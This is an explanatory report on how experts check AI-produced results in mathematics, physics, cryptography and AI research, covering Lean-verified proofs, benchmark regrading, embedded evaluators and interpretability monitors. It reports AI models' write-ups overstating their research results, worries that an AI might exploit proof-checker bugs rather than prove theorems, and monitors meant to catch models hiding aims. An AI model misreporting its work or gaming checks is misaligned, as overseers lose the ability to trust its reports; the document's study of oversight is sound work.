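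Showing people the evidence behind a prediction may also help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people checked facts with an AI assistant. They worked on the statements the AI was least confident about, and on these people were more accurate than the assistant. The assistant's verdict could mislead them, but they could still use its search results and verified quotations, much as Khan and colleagues' judges used quotations from the stories.

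### Questions without an answer key

In all these experiments, someone already had the answers or a substitute for them. For the X-rays, the substitute was the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test. A participant who was right when the five were wrong would have lost marks. Similarly, a classifier validated on accepted paintings would lose marks for correcting an expert's mistake.

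There is a good argument that the results carry over to questions nobody can answer, because the judges never saw the answer key and so were in the same position as if none existed. But the researchers had the key, which let them see that longer training without a critic was making a model worse, or that one weak-to-strong method beat another. The test questions may also have been easier than those on which supervisors most need help.

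Some errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Depending on the test, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the remaining errors, the models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which this check cannot distinguish from a correct answer.

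In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes confirm an answer that nobody knew beforehand. For most other questions, researchers can only assume that a method that works on known answers will also work on unknown ones.

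## How experts reviewed AI results in mathematics, physics and cryptography

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof, which he had made with the company's model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct. Physicists, cryptographers and AI researchers had no tool like Lean for most of what they had to judge.

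### What a proof checker verifies

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are usually so many steps that only a computer can check them all.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In a formal version, "a is even" means that a = 2k for some whole number k. The proof has to start from two even numbers, 2k and 2m, and supply a whole number whose double is their sum. If it supplies k + m, the checker uses a rule of arithmetic from its library to confirm that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). The checker rejects a proof that supplies k × m instead.

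A computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone understands it. People have to trust the kernel, the small program that does the final checking, but not the author. This suits AI-written proofs, which have become much faster to produce. Hales recalls that people needed about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

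Shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to interpret such results, and listed four questions to ask about AI-written code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

| Question | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's library |
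| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

The first answer is especially reassuring because, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, the statement was already in the library, so Alpöge could not tailor it to suit his proof. But he had announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader conjecture than the one the certificate covers.

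The fourth question became more urgent during 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who developed one of the checkers, recalls a short spike in the number of bugs found in the Lean kernel and similar programs once AI had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Using several checkers guards against this only if they don't all have the same bug. Breitner's checker has a stronger safeguard, a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

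Careful reading by experts is slower and can miss errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. A specific error in a proof is often much easier to confirm than to find, which is also the idea behind the debate experiments.

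### When the formal statement is not the theorem

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If the formal version also allows zero, it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a statement but would reject every attempted proof, so people would discover this mistake.

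A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. In an extreme case, any claim about "all even prime numbers greater than 2" is true, since there are none. A checker would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it was empty.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

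Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the fact that a proof exists the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

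The code may also fail to match the written argument. Torres summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory is part of the physics of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI produced such a proof and gave it to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) contains their statements, in which they describe what they still had to do once a computer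 could check the logic.

On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were focusing on whether the definitions and problem statements in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, they reported that the formal theorem had initially been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

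Lean could not have found this gap, because the original theorem was correct as stated. The committee's acceptance therefore rests on a mechanical check and on five specialists' judgment that their own tests are strong enough. Others can now question that judgment, because the committee has released both the Lean and the written proofs.

Douglas and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. Proof checkers can't detect missing citations, because citations don't affect whether a proof is valid, but specialists who know the literature can. The finding affects how much of the achievement belongs to the AI system, but not whether the theorem is true.

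The committee held back OpenAI's material while it did this work, and other scientists objected. The committee argued that a short, fixed delay was justified because the public could then see the material together with an account of what it did and did not establish, but it also thought a group should not set the rules for its own delays. It therefore released the remaining material, labeled as unassessed, and decided to withhold nothing more until physicists had openly discussed the question.

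### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of another well-known conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains the problem with two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables the two still differ only in their plus and minus signs. Mathematicians know a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the best known method for the permanent takes roughly twice as much work with each extra row and column. The conjecture is that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most some fixed power of the table's size.

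Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp((log n)^(4/3)), ignoring constants. With natural logarithms, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). That power is 2 when n is about 3,000 and 3 when n is about 500 billion. The power grows without limit, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, is slightly weaker but still enough to prove the conjecture.

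Both companies supplied formal proofs. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that three days later no mathematician had completely checked Anthropic's by hand, and that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at some key steps. Lean already checks the logic, so the second proof helps most in judging whether the formal statements define the problem correctly, which Lean cannot check. If the two companies wrote their statements separately, they are less likely to have misdefined the problem in the same way.

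Specialists still had to judge what the result meant, which a proof checker could not do. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that the more famous P versus NP problem would need new methods, according to 张.

Some experts now accept a formal proof before studying it. Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of a theorem in 2016, discusses OpenAI's proof of the stronger one in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumed that the proof was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". That presumption is reasonable if somebody has asked Buzzard's four questions about the code, but Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done so for many of OpenAI's October results.

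### Physics answers first marked wrong

Physicists rarely have formal proofs, so they often test AI systems on problems whose answers they already know. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right field could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers converted formulas to hard-to-guess numbers and compared each AI agent's final answers with the specialists'.

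At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong than it had. The researchers rechecked the mismatches and consulted the physicists concerned, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

This is strong evidence that Astra was right, because two calculations are unlikely to reach the same hard-to-guess number by accident. The evidence would be stronger if the physicists had reworked their solutions without knowing Astra's answer, because someone who knows which number to expect may stop looking for mistakes once they reach it.

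Chandra and colleagues describe such rechecks only for answers that had seemed wrong. If Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The corrections also matter for other tests, because a wrong reference solution causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, as a wrong attribution does in tests of neural networks that attribute paintings. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports in its full title that regrading by experts revealed "broken evaluations". Rembrandt scholars usually can't check an attribution the way a physicist can check a solution, by redoing the calculation and finding the faulty line.

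*PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, warns that a correct number does not prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. Physicists can gain more confidence by testing a result's consequences. In February 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula in particle physics, and another OpenAI model proved it. According to the paper, which Roberts (2026) quotes in a discussion among Lean users, the researchers checked the solution by hand with an established method. They also showed that it obeyed several known identities, none of them evident on inspection. A wrong formula would be unlikely to pass all these tests.

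### Correct proofs and practical risk in cryptography

An attack on a cryptographic system can be unusually easy to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the estimated work from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The published code can generate new HAWK-256 keys and test the attack on them.

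Nobody can run the attack on the larger versions. It lowered the estimate for breaking HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, which would still take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second. The claim that the attack weakens these versions therefore depends on mathematical analysis. HAWK's designers accepted the analysis and withdrew the scheme from the US competition for new standards, although no working system was in danger.

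On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods that includes HAWK. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

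A proof checker can confirm that such an algorithm solves the stated problem within the stated number of steps. Whether the algorithm endangers data depends on other questions, such as whether systems in use rely on that exact problem, how large a quantum computer the attack would need and whether somebody will improve it. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

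The US standards agency, NIST, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Because NIST issued those standards itself, the panel's view is a useful second opinion. Other cryptographers can now examine the finding about the present standards, but the expectation that the attack will improve is a forecast, which could be wrong even if the proofs are flawless.

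### AI research without a decisive check

Much scientific work produces nothing as easy to check as a formal proof or a working cryptographic key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Those researchers were well placed to find faults because they knew the questions better than almost anyone, but they may also have favoured their own approach. Two rejections are too few to show how often AI research fails such a review.

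Epoch AI, a research group, used a more objective measure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked AI models to invent a method of training AI systems, then compared their methods with a recent human one that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

Epoch could detect the exaggeration because it had measured how well the methods worked and had a human result for comparison. Someone with only a write-up would have to repeat the experiments, which had cost thousands of dollars, or accept the model's claims unchecked. Newer models did better on the same task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

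### Assessors inside the companies

The leading AI companies have unreleased models, and outsiders without access cannot repeat experiments on them. Critics of proprietary art classifiers face a similar obstacle. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

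In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms let the assessors test claims that outsiders would otherwise have to accept on trust. Other readers can check the verdict only in part, because they must rely on the assessors' account and cannot see what the company removed. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating, for each redaction, whether the missing material affects their conclusions.

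Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it if the company releases the model before the report appears. The Yang–Mills committee applied a policy on delays but decided that it should not set that policy itself. An AI company has a more direct interest than the committee did, since an unfavourable report could hurt its sales.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Assessors with enough access could also look inside a model as well as judge its answers. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a neural network to find out what it is doing and why. If they could read a model's reasons reliably, people might detect a deceptive answer even when they could not judge the answer itself.

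In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to achieve. The team shifted its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are already based on such tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

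A translation of this kind is itself a machine verdict. It may read fluently and still be wrong, and readers cannot check it against the original because the original is a very long list of numbers. Researchers could give the tools a known-answer test by training models to hide particular facts or aims, then asking people who don't know what was hidden to find it from the translations. The test should also include models that were not trained to hide anything.
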